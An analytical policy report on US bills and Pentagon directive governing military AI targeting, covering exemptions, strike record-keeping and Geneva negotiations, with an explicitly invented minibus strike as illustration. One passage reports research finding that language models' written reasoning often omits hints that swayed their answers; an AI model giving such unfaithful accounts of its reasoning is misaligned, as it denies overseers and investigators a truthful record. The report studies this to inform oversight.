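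The House provision covers more software than the Senate committee's. It extends to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. That plainly includes a program that picks a minibus out of hours of drone video and recommends it as a target. The Senate committee's wording begins at target validation, the check that a potential target meets the criteria for attack. The maker of a program that only finds and ranks possible targets could argue that the program's work ends before that step, even though its output may have determined which vehicles anyone looks at.

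A second proposal from Jacobs, section 1502, would create a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 would have the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group write doctrine for unmanned autonomous systems, with no specific safeguards beyond compliance with safety and legal requirements.

Negotiators could combine the House's wider scope with the Senate's more detailed duties, which could work well, but they could just as easily combine the Senate's narrower scope with the House's deference.

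### The administration and the groups that wanted more

The administration had set out its general position before the Senate committee finished its bill. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order and the president's June memorandum both leave the detailed rules to the executive branch. The Arms Control Association says the Senate's interest in legislating stems partly from unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

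The administration could accept much of section 1647, which opens with a policy endorsing wider use of autonomy, but the prohibitions would affect it more. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a vendor cannot refuse a use that the law permits. If Congress banned lethal force without appropriate human judgement, that use would no longer be lawful, and a company in Anthropic's position could cite the statute as well as its own policy. The company and the Pentagon might still disagree about what "appropriate" means, because the term's meaning is widely disputed.

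Outside groups generally welcomed the Senate text as a beginning. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it "takes initial steps". Carson's group complained that the House bill did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. It also cited its own poll, in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. Support was strong, but the proposition was modest, since the Pentagon's present policy already calls for human judgement. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to put "robust guardrails" in the final act.

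According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills it compared would systematically require the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before deploying it. The bills also don't provide for investigations or other responses when AI has contributed to civilian deaths. An investigation of the minibus strike would therefore still depend on the military's existing procedures, and the Pentagon has sharply cut resources for those since early 2025.

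The bills also place no limit on the pace of strikes. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day, and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict". Just Security calls on Congress to consider how safeguards can keep up with campaigns of that size. It also notes that the US military tends to resist restrictions on pace, so a limit on pace may be the hardest addition to get through Congress.

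## Which weapons and strikes fall outside the requirements?

The duties in the directive and the bills apply only to certain weapons, and only when certain organisations use them. Some exemptions are easy to defend, such as those for ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Other exemptions could exclude much of the software that now finds targets, even under a bill that expressly mentions AI that recommends targets.

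### What skips senior review under the directive

Directive 3000.09, from the U.S. Department of Defense, does not apply at all to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excuses four groups of weapons from senior review, although its rules on design, testing and legal review still apply to them:

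- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against very fast or very numerous attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel
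- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The semi-autonomous group includes even homing missiles that find their target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a bus has driven into view by then, the seeker may lock onto it instead. The missile's classification therefore depends on how well the crew predicted what would be in view, and the directive does not specify how high the probability must be.

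CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". That rigour gives programme managers a good reason to design weapons that fit an exemption. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had the features that trigger a review or any that did had received a waiver. The statement is old, but it means that the 2012 directive's main safeguard had not stopped or changed any weapon in its first six years.

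The HALO Act, Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, copies the four groups but narrows two. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from review only if it had no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone with software that let it attack on its own would need review even if its unit's orders forbade that mode. Systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles would also need review if they fired over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

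### How much time a missile leaves

A numerical example shows the military case for exempting fast defences. Suppose the curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a warship's radar until the missile is 27 km away. The crew must destroy it at least 3 km away, or the fragments may still hit the ship. The radar needs 8 seconds to confirm the track, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to fly 3 km.

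| | Missile at 900 metres per second | Missile at 300 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 27 km to 3 km | 27 s | 80 s |
| Minus radar tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Minus interceptor flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for a decision | 14 s | 67 s |
| Left per missile if 12 arrive together | about 1 s | under 6 s |

Whether a weapon needs to fire automatically depends on the attack as well as the weapon. No officer can judge a dozen fast missiles with one second for each, but a single slow missile leaves more than a minute, which is enough time for a trained officer to approve the shot.

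The need to fire quickly justifies dropping human approval of each shot, but little else. An officer usually decides to switch a system to automatic mode before any missile appears, with time to check which aircraft and ships are nearby. A law could name that officer as the person responsible without slowing the defence.

The case for exemption also weakens when targets are harder to tell apart. Few civilian objects fly just above the waves at 900 metres per second, but an airliner or a friendly jet can resemble an enemy aircraft on radar. The directive's term "materiel" seems to include crewed aircraft, so its exemption may cover shots that kill people. The exemption for weapons that guard uncrewed vessels is also harder to justify, since a late decision there would mean losing equipment, not a crew. Speed is a poor argument for automatic attacks on rocket launchers or trucks, because a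 commander usually has minutes to decide.

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a technology should be judged by its record in tested situations, even if it works nothing like the person it replaces. It cites an analysis of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The comparison suits missile defence fairly well because engineers can repeatedly fire test missiles at a ship's defences. It is much weaker for a drone hunting vehicles in a town, since an enemy will disguise its trucks and nobody has millions of recorded attacks to learn from.

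### How the bills exempt defences

Section 10 of the HALO Act exempts defensive systems when there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement, provided that death or serious injury is not "a reasonably foreseeable consequence". A gun that might drop debris on a crowded street would therefore probably not qualify. Exempt systems must still meet the act's testing rules, but not its rules on design, senior review and prohibited uses, which include the duty to identify a designated commander.

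The time condition is also awkward to apply because it depends on the circumstances of an attack, while most of the rules it waives concern design, which engineers must settle years earlier. The same gun may face a dozen fast missiles one day and a single slow drone the next, and the act does not specify whether the gun's makers must follow the design rules.

The wording on drones is worse, because read literally it exempts drones themselves. The exemption covers "systems employed exclusively for the defense against" incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles, but lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item. The drafters presumably meant defences against drones. The official text from the U.S. Congress has the same wording. The conditions on time and foreseeable death would still exclude a drone that attacks occupied vehicles from the exemption. However, an interceptor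 drone could qualify without being "exclusively" defensive, as a gun would have to be. This could soon matter for many weapons, because the defence bill that negotiators brought to the U.S. House of Representatives in December has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones.

Beyer's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a simpler and broader exemption. The bill exempts any "United States missile defense system", with no condition about time or civilian deaths. It also exempts any other defence system designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" when an enemy uses them against the United States or its forces. A rocket launcher firing at American troops is such a weapon, so the maker of a drone that hunts these launchers could claim the exemption. Adding the word "incoming" would close most of that gap. But the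 exemption would not cover an American anti-drone gun protecting an ally's city unless the gun counted as missile defence.

Kelly's bill has no comparable exemption. It would not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats "where human supervision remains part of the operational design", but its other duties would still apply to them.

### Cyber weapons and mines

Section 10 also repeats the directive's exclusions for cyber weapons and mines. An autonomous program that cut the power to a hospital could kill patients, but the HALO Act would not require a designated commander for it. Kelly's bill has a similar effect because it defines the use of force as "kinetic". Beyer's bill has no cyber exemption but does not define force, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a cyberattack.

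It is reasonable to exclude mines because they have their own body of law, but neither the directive nor the HALO Act defines a mine. Most people would call a device an autonomous weapon if it waits on the seabed and releases a homing torpedo when its sensors detect a submarine, but its maker could still call it a mine.

### Software that recommends targets

The HALO Act covers AI that recommends targets only if it is part of a weapon. The act applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". Section 10 exempts systems that "are not weapon systems" and any otherwise covered system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets.

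The Pentagon could argue that Maven is not a weapon system because it only displays and ranks targets and passes on orders, while separate aircraft and missiles do the damage. Opponents could reasonably reply that the exemption for identification makes sense only if the drafters thought some targeting software could count as a weapon system, since a weapon system whose sole purpose is to identify targets is otherwise close to a contradiction. The act also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, while the directive uses "select and engage".

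If that reply succeeded, the act would cover Maven, which does much more than identify targets. But it might still exempt a separate detection program that only draws boxes around vehicles in drone video, and such a program could make the mistake that killed the nine people in the minibus. The word "outcome" might bring the program under the act, because a lawyer could argue that the outcome of that identification was a strike. The act does not define "weapon system", and the directive leaves the definition to the Pentagon's dictionary, so the department would be the first to decide what the act covers.

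The exemption for systems that are not weapons also exempts them from the HALO Act's bans on certain uses, which include tracking people in the United States without a warrant and removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The software used for these tasks is usually not a weapon. The drafters almost certainly did not want this result. Senator Schiff's office (2026) presents protection from unlawful domestic surveillance as one of the bill's main purposes, but a government lawyer could argue that section 10 exempts much of the software involved.

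Beyer's bill avoids the problem by covering any use of force "involving" an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", whether or not the system is a weapon. Maven easily fits that description, but the bill doesn't define the term, and a program that schedules fuel deliveries for a bomber might fit too. The Pentagon would have to decide in its procedures which systems count, and it could exclude Maven. The heading of the new section and a sponsor's statement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026) both refer to AI-enabled "weapons systems", which would give the Pentagon some support for a narrow reading.

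The bill's rule on human oversight is also limited to decisions to use a system for an "intentionally lethal purpose". A commander who attacks a parked rocket launcher may intend only to destroy it. If the strike kills a family sheltering behind the launcher, it is lethal but did not have a lethal purpose. The duty to identify the responsible commander or operator does not have this limit.

Two bills in Congress offer clearer definitions. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024), from Senator Welch's office, describes a bill that covered AI-enabled "weapons, targeting, and related decision support systems". The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* is more specific and would extend Pentagon policy to AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation"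 (weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target). JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that this provision was still in the bill the committee approved. The provision would give the Pentagon a year to write the policy and would not require it to suspend any current operation in the meantime.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change." In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. Clark said that AI may consider the same factors, but that understanding how it reaches a decision is almost impossible. This is a strong reason to regulate the software even though it doesn't fire weapons, since it can replace the people who would have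 caught a mistake.

| Text | Targeting software such as Maven | Fast defences | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Outside, apart from the general AI principles | Inside, but many skip senior review | Outside |
| HALO Act | Probably outside | Mostly outside, if time is short and no death or serious injury is foreseeable | Mostly outside |
| Beyer's bill | Inside, unless the Pentagon defines it out | Outside | Unclear |
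| Kelly's bill | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| House committee's provision | Inside, once the Pentagon writes the policy | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |

### The qualifying phrases in Kelly's bill

Kelly's bill, also in the U.S. Senate, covers any "artificial intelligence capability" of the Defense Department, so it has few outright exemptions. Its limits come from two phrases that qualify its design requirements. Even the requirement that a system operate consistently with the law applies only "to the maximum extent practicable," although the law of armed conflict binds the people who use the system in any case. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" qualifies the requirement that operators have the means to supervise the weapon, stop it, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it.

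"Appropriate given system design" is a much weaker standard than "practicable", because the manufacturer chooses the design. Under "practicable", an inspector could at least raise questions of cost and engineering, such as why a rival's drone has an abort link when this one does not. The bill also uses "appropriate given system design" in its definition of ultimate human responsibility. The Pentagon's testing director must certify that an unsupervised autonomous weapon allows for that responsibility, so even a weapon that nobody can stop after launch might pass. Congress could require the director to decide whether the mission justifies leaving out a way to stop the weapon, and to give reasons.

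### Agencies, allies and contractors

The directive binds only the Defense Department, including military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. It does not bind the CIA, which has carried out its own drone strikes. Beyer's bill covers force "by the Armed Forces", and Kelly's covers systems that the department develops, acquires or operates. The HALO Act's prohibited uses would also apply to any other federal agency with which the department shares AI systems, data or analysis. But that agency would not have to name a designated commander for a strike, and the act would not cover software that the agency built itself.

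Allies face even fewer requirements. The directive subjects foreign sales of autonomous weapons to the usual export and disclosure reviews, but it does not require the buyer to exercise any level of human judgement. The HALO Act's sharing rule covers only federal agencies. If American software mislabelled the minibus and an American analyst passed the coordinates to an ally, whose own crew then fired, none of the bills would clearly require anyone on either side to name a responsible person. Beyer's bill would apply if an American commander struck a target that an ally's AI recommended, because the force would still involve an AI-enabled system.

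Contractors can affect many strikes without taking part in any of them. Suppose a company's engineer lowers the confidence a program needs to label a vehicle a missile launcher, and the share of civilian vehicles it flags rises from one to five in 1,000. In a district with 10,000 civilian vehicles, analysts would receive 50 false alarms instead of 10. The directive requires a new senior review after a large enough change to an autonomous weapon's algorithm, but it has no such rule for software that is not a weapon.

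The bills place their duties on the defense secretary, who can pass them on to companies through contracts. The Arms Control Association describes the January order that vendors accept "any lawful use". The order restricts a company's power to refuse a use but does not make its engineers answerable for the results. The HALO Act would protect military AI developers who report concerns, which might encourage the engineer to speak up. Kelly's bill would require operators to retrain when software changes, which could warn them about the extra false alarms. But an engineer can change a threshold in an afternoon, and the bill sets no deadline for the retraining.

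## What records of target selection must be kept?

Suppose an engineer had lowered the targeting software's confidence threshold two days before the strike on the minibus. The battalion commander would not have known, and an investigator could find out only if someone had kept a record of the software's settings, because the wreckage and drone video would not show the change. The "traceable" principle in Directive 3000.09 does not expressly require a log of each strike, but two of the bills in Congress would require records detailed enough to review an individual strike.

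### What Schiff's and Kelly's bills would have the Pentagon record

Schiff's HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require every covered weapon system to keep "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to identify the designated commander and be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". Kelly's Senate bill has almost the same list but covers only "relevant" target selection data. Unlike the HALO Act, it would require records only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a manufacturer could argue that a small munition has no room for a log.

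Kelly's clause, however, covers any AI capability, including the program that labelled the minibus an ammunition truck. The HALO Act's clause covers weapon systems and probably not separate targeting software. The munition's log might then show that the operator selected a vehicle and that the munition followed it correctly, but the Act would not require any records from the program that made the mistake. This is probably the worst flaw in the Act's record clause.

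Neither clause clearly covers everyone who took part in the strike. "Human operator actions" in Kelly's bill fits the person who launched the munition, but the bill elsewhere refers to commanders and operators separately. Read literally, the clause therefore omits the battalion commander's approval. The HALO Act adds the designated commander's identity, but under its definition that appears to be the four-star officer. The analyst who passed the vehicle on may not appear under either bill. Officials could reasonably log all of these people anyway, because a review would be of little use without those records. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a record of each person who nominated, reviewed, approved or attacked the target.

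Neither bill defines "decision logic". A lawyer might take it to mean the weapon's instructions, such as which types of vehicle it may attack, where and for how long. An engineer might take it to mean the calculation that turned an image into the label "ammunition truck". Software can store both the instructions and the calculation, but people can't read the calculation.

The HALO Act also requires senior officials to verify "secure logging to enable traceability" before a weapon reaches the troops. Semi-autonomous munitions with no autonomous mode are exempt from that review, so nobody would have to verify secure logging for the munition that hit the minibus. However, a separate clause requires every covered system to be protected against tampering.

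Beyer's bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no record-keeping clause, so units would not have to keep the result of the second-source check. The Pentagon would have to report how far the bill's rules had prevented or delayed strikes, and could therefore end up with better records of those effects than of its targets.

Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, according to Just Security. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's version of the defence bill would have systems keep records of target selection data and logic, much as Kelly proposed.

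### Incidents, near misses and reports to Congress

Both Senate bills would also create a central repository of incidents. Under the HALO Act, the Pentagon's testing director would use it to collect and analyse operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour. The act's exemptions do not apply to the section that creates the repository. A ship's automatic gun could therefore be exempt from the record clause, but its failures would still belong in the repository, though there might be little data to explain them.

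Kelly's bill describes more fully what units must report, including malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and failures in the interaction between people and machines. As under the Senate committee's defence bill, units must also report cases where a system wrongly selected a target but nobody attacked it. These near misses are valuable because they expose a fault before it kills anyone, and there are likely to be many more of them than fatal errors.

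The number of reports depends on what "selected" means. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 vehicles a day and analysts reject 5 per cent as mistakes. If a nomination counts as a selection, the unit must file 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year. That is manageable if the software files them automatically. For comparison, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and controllers report their own errors, receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. If only an approved target counts as selected, the unit does not have to report the mistakes that analysts catch before approval, and most of the useful reports are lost.

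A repository also omits errors that nobody notices. If the assessment after a strike wrongly recorded a destroyed ammunition truck, nobody would have a reason to report an error. Finding such errors means checking strikes that appear to have gone well, which neither bill requires. If four of 2,000 strikes were mistaken, reviewers choosing strikes at random would have to examine about 320 for an even chance of including at least one of the four, and they would still have to recognise the mistake.

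Kelly's bill, like the committee's, would model the repository on aviation safety reporting. NASA removes names from the reports it receives, but investigators need names to establish who approved a strike. The US Air Force deals with this problem by holding two investigations after a serious aircraft accident. One is a confidential safety investigation meant to prevent another accident, and the other is a legal investigation that produces a report for public release. Both can use the same flight data, but the promise of confidentiality protects what witnesses tell the safety investigators. A similar division would suit AI-assisted strikes, with names kept in the strike record but not in the repository.

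The HALO Act would give Congress more information than the other two bills would. Every six months the Pentagon would have to send Congress after-action reports on significant uses of AI, with an assessment of human oversight and a "detailed accounting" of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. It would also have to list fielded systems that do not comply with the act and explain why any remain in service. An annual report would identify gaps in the infrastructure for traceability and forensics, which suggests the drafters doubted that the Pentagon could already produce good records everywhere.

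The reports required by Kelly's bill would list autonomous weapons in development or in service, describe steps towards compliance and offer recommendations, but they would not have to count incidents. Congress would hear about trends in the repository only in classified briefings, held at least twice a year. Under either bill, Congress would receive the Pentagon's account of its records rather than the records.

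### How long, in what form, and for whom?

Neither bill sets a period for keeping records. The HALO Act refers to "ongoing maintenance", which could mean keeping them for five years or only until the next software update. Military prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge of dereliction, so if the Pentagon deleted a record after 90 days, they would be without it for most of that time.

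Limited storage is a weak reason to delete video of strikes. An hour of compressed high-definition video at five megabits a second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes, so an hour for each of 2,000 strikes would take up about 4.5 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial hard drive. Keeping all the video of vehicles that nobody attacked would cost much more, but the Pentagon could keep a random sample.

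The bills do not set a format either. Suppose the targeting software uses UTC, the approval system uses local time and the munition counts seconds from launch. An investigator who misjudges the gap between these clocks by a minute may wrongly conclude that the commander approved the strike before the analyst had finished reviewing the video. A common clock, one target number across all systems and a list of required fields would prevent most such problems.

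The HALO Act makes a system's technologies and data sources available to "relevant personnel of the Department with the necessary clearance level", but gives no access to courts, victims' families or independent investigators. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that documentation should support "independent review, not just internal record keeping". Review by the Pentagon's inspector general is not guaranteed either, because the defense secretary can block the office's investigations on certain national security grounds, although Congress must then be told.

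Under the HALO Act, the secretary would have to stop using an existing system that could not produce the required records, because the attestation to Congress covers compliance with the record clause. That sanction is strong, but it applies to a whole system, not to a missing record of one strike. If the log for the minibus had vanished, neither bill would presume anyone was at fault or require an outside inquiry. Congress could at least require the responsible commander to explain a missing record in writing and an independent official to check whether the system failed or someone deleted the file.

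### A record of the strike on the minibus

The strike entries in the record below are invented. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the software flags a vehicle when its score for a military type passes the threshold.

| Field | Entry | Can current systems supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Drone video from 14:02:10 to 14:04:25, with camera position and a warning of glare | Yes, if staff keep the original clip |
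| Model version | Vehicle detector 4.2, with a stored copy | The version number, yes; a copy depends on the contract |
| Score and threshold | Ammunition truck, 0.87; threshold 0.80, which a named engineer lowered from 0.90 two days earlier | Yes |
| Alternatives | Minibus, 0.09; other, 0.04; the screen showed only "ammunition truck" | Yes, if the software saves the lower scores and the screen |
| Other evidence | No radio intercepts; nobody contacted the soldier near the road | Only if staff enter it |
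| Analyst | Name; clip open for 41 seconds; passed on; reason: "covered load, heading for depot" | Name and time, yes; the reason only if the analyst types it |
| Commander | Name; request open for 65 seconds; approved; expected no civilian deaths; reason: "resupply for rocket unit" | Name and time, yes; the reason only if someone enters it |
| Operator and munition | Name; launch at 14:31:00; munition's software version; video until two seconds before impact; abort available but unused | Mostly, while the data link works |
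| Result | "Truck destroyed"; nine days later, corrected to "minibus, nine civilians dead" | Only if someone investigates |

Ordinary software can log what the machine did and when each person acted. Since Maven handles both the first detection and the order to strike, it could in principle record much of the sequence. Connecting systems from different companies is harder. Fields about what people knew or thought are the least reliable, because software can't infer that from a click.

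The most revealing entry in this example is the threshold. At the old setting of 0.90, a vehicle with a score of 0.87 would never have reached the analyst. The investigation would therefore have to include the engineer and whoever accepted the change, as well as the commander. They may have had a good reason to lower the threshold, such as a run of missed trucks, but without this entry the investigator would probably not think to ask about the change.

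The score of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance that the vehicle is an ammunition truck only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its labels are right about as often as its scores indicate. A model calibrated on clear desert images may give scores that are far too high in glare or dust.

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a district contains 20 ammunition trucks, and lowering the software's threshold increases the number it flags from 16 to 18 but also increases false alarms from 10 to 50. The share of correct flags falls from about 62 per cent to about 26 per cent. A useful record would therefore include how many vehicles the software flagged that day and how many of its flags analysts rejected.

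The times are limited evidence, because a commander may have read an intelligence file for an hour before opening the request, or may have spent the 65 seconds on the telephone. But an approval after two seconds would be hard to defend if the commander had seen nothing else about the target. People who expect an inquiry may type whatever reasons protect them. A menu of ready-made reasons would be worse than typed ones, since the officer could choose "matches description" every time.

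A record can also protect a careful officer. Here it would show that the commander never saw the score for a minibus and had reason to trust the analyst.

Keeping these records need not slow the campaign much, since the software would fill in most fields automatically. If the analyst and the commander each spent 20 seconds per strike recording a reason, 2,000 strikes would take about 22 hours of staff time, spread over many people. In an emergency, officers could dictate their reasons or add them immediately afterwards, with the time of entry visible.

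### Why a log may not explain the choice

The program that labelled the minibus is a neural network, which turns an image into scores through millions of multiplications and additions. Training adjusted the numbers used in this calculation until the network usually gave the right label. Its designers did not write a rule such as "a long vehicle with a canvas cover is an ammunition truck". A complete log of the calculation would therefore be accurate but nearly useless to a court.

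Some tools highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the label, but these highlights can be convincing and still mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some of the methods still produced similar highlights, so they could not reliably show why the network had produced a label.

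Rerunning the same model is more useful. If staff have kept the original clip, the exact model and its settings, investigators can repeat the calculation, then remove the glare from the roof or show the vehicle from another angle to see whether the label changes. This would not fully explain how the network works, but it could show that the software regularly mislabeled bright roofs as canvas covers. A sensible definition of "decision logic" would therefore require the Pentagon to keep what investigators need to repeat the calculation. The record must also include the original output, because different chips can produce slightly different scores.

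Language models raise a different problem because they can give fluent but incomplete reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

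Newer models may do better, and results from quiz questions may not apply to strikes. But a language model summarising evidence on a vehicle could be influenced by a note saying that a senior officer already suspects the vehicle, then mention only its covered load in the explanation. An investigator should therefore treat the explanation as part of the model's output and keep everything the model received, including the note. Otherwise a false account of the choice could enter the record as its "decision logic".

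Models also change during a war. Besides Claude, Maven has used a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Just Security. If a company updates a model every week and deletes old versions, investigators who start a month later cannot rerun the version that was used. A vision model with 100 million parameters, at two bytes each, takes up only about 200 megabytes, so the Pentagon could keep every version. The largest language models are far bigger and often run on a company's own servers, so the Pentagon would need contracts that require companies to preserve the versions it used.

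The munition may destroy the last part of the record when it explodes. It can transmit video and data until shortly before impact, unless an enemy has jammed the link. A ground station can still store the munition's orders, software version and last known position. But if an autonomous drone attacks after losing contact, the record of its choice of target might not survive. Congress could accept that loss for attacks on warships at sea and forbid drones from attacking without contact in populated areas, but neither record clause makes that distinction.

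### Flight recorders and existing strike files

Aviation regulators have already answered most of the questions that the bills leave open. American rules require airliners built since 2002 to record at least 88 measurements and to keep the last 25 hours of operation on flight data recorders that can survive severe impact and fire. After a serious accident, the airline must preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators request it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which neither operates nor regulates airlines, can then analyse the data.

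A similar recorder, which can weigh several kilograms, would not fit inside most small munitions, and an enemy might recover it. But most of what an investigator needs to know about the minibus happened before launch, on computers in a headquarters, where records don't need armour. The Pentagon could adopt aviation's fixed list of fields, retention periods and independent readers for those records.

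The comparison with aviation is weaker after the event. An airliner crash is obvious, and the airline usually wants to prevent another. A military unit may not know that it hit a minibus, and it has less reason to look for a mistake that harmed only foreign civilians.

American forces already keep records of their strikes, including target files, mission reports, video, chat messages and estimates of civilian harm. These can show what an officer approved and what the weapon hit, but they weren't designed to show which alternatives a program ranked lower or when an engineer changed a threshold. Similarly, the annual civilian casualty reports that Congress ordered in 2017 had to give the date, place and type of each operation and the estimated casualties, but not whether software had found the target. Just Security notes that the legal and policy framework on civilian harm remains intact on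 paper despite the cuts, so the Pentagon could add these details without creating a new framework.

General law on government records fills some of the gap. Federal agencies must preserve records of their important decisions, and officials can't lawfully destroy them at will. There is an exception when the country is at war or hostile action seems imminent. The head of an agency can then authorise the destruction of records at military sites outside the continental United States, but only if keeping them would be against the national interest, or if they take up urgently needed space and have too little value to justify it. A specific duty to copy strike logs to a secure site in the United States would make that exception much less important.

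### Secrecy

The obvious objection to detailed records is that they would help an enemy. A leaked log could reveal how sharp the drone's camera was and which disguises lowered the software's score. If canvas covers caused the mistake, an enemy might put canvas on buses to provoke more mistaken strikes, or remove it from trucks to avoid being targeted. Analysts and officers named in the log could face reprisals. Keeping all these details in one place could also attract hackers.

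This is a strong argument against publishing complete records but a much weaker one against keeping them, because armed forces already store secret plans, intelligence and weapon data. Even CIGI, which advocates openness, agrees that sensitive operational information will always need protection. There is a precedent in aviation, where federal law generally bars the safety board from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings, but its investigators can listen to them and publish the relevant parts as a transcript.

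Different readers could therefore receive different parts of the strike record. Investigators with security clearances and no place in the chain of command could see all of it. The families of the people on the minibus could learn who carried out the attack, that software mislabelled the vehicle, and which checks failed, without learning the camera's resolution. The public could see how many strikes began with a software recommendation and how many of those killed civilians. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for transparency about the uses and impacts of military AI, which these figures would partly provide.

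Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know whether someone has altered a log. A standard technique that can help is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. When the strike ends, a computer sends the hash to an independent office, which cannot reconstruct the record from it. If investigators later open the record, they can calculate the hash again, and even a one-second change to the commander's approval time would produce a different result. The hash cannot show that the original entries were true, but it would reveal whether anyone rewrote them after learning that the supposed truck was a minibus.

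## What do other states and international proposals require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main effort to write one takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. After more than ten years of talks, they have agreed on some wording about human responsibility, but it is not legally binding.

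### The wording agreed in Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted a "set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group worked from a draft called the rolling text and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

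The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) says that people and states remain answerable for their decisions about these weapons because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also says that states "must ensure individual accountability", partly by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

The draft ties individual accountability to states' existing obligations, though the term sounds stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09. It would not make a commander guilty of anything if the commander could not have foreseen the drone's attack on the bus. It also does not require anyone to identify who in the chain of command is responsible for an engagement.

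Under the draft, states "must" ensure accountability but only "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", through several measures. Those responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. The draft does include one firm rule on control, which prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires.

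The December draft requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law, but it has no clause on keeping records. At a consultation in January, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Traceability was back in the July draft, which had a paragraph requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

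A general traceability requirement does not oblige anyone to log each strike. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

### Late cuts and a wide definition

In the last week the chair, In den Bosch, cut the draft to keep every government's support. The December version had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch explains why he removed the paragraph on this subject in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.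 Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands.

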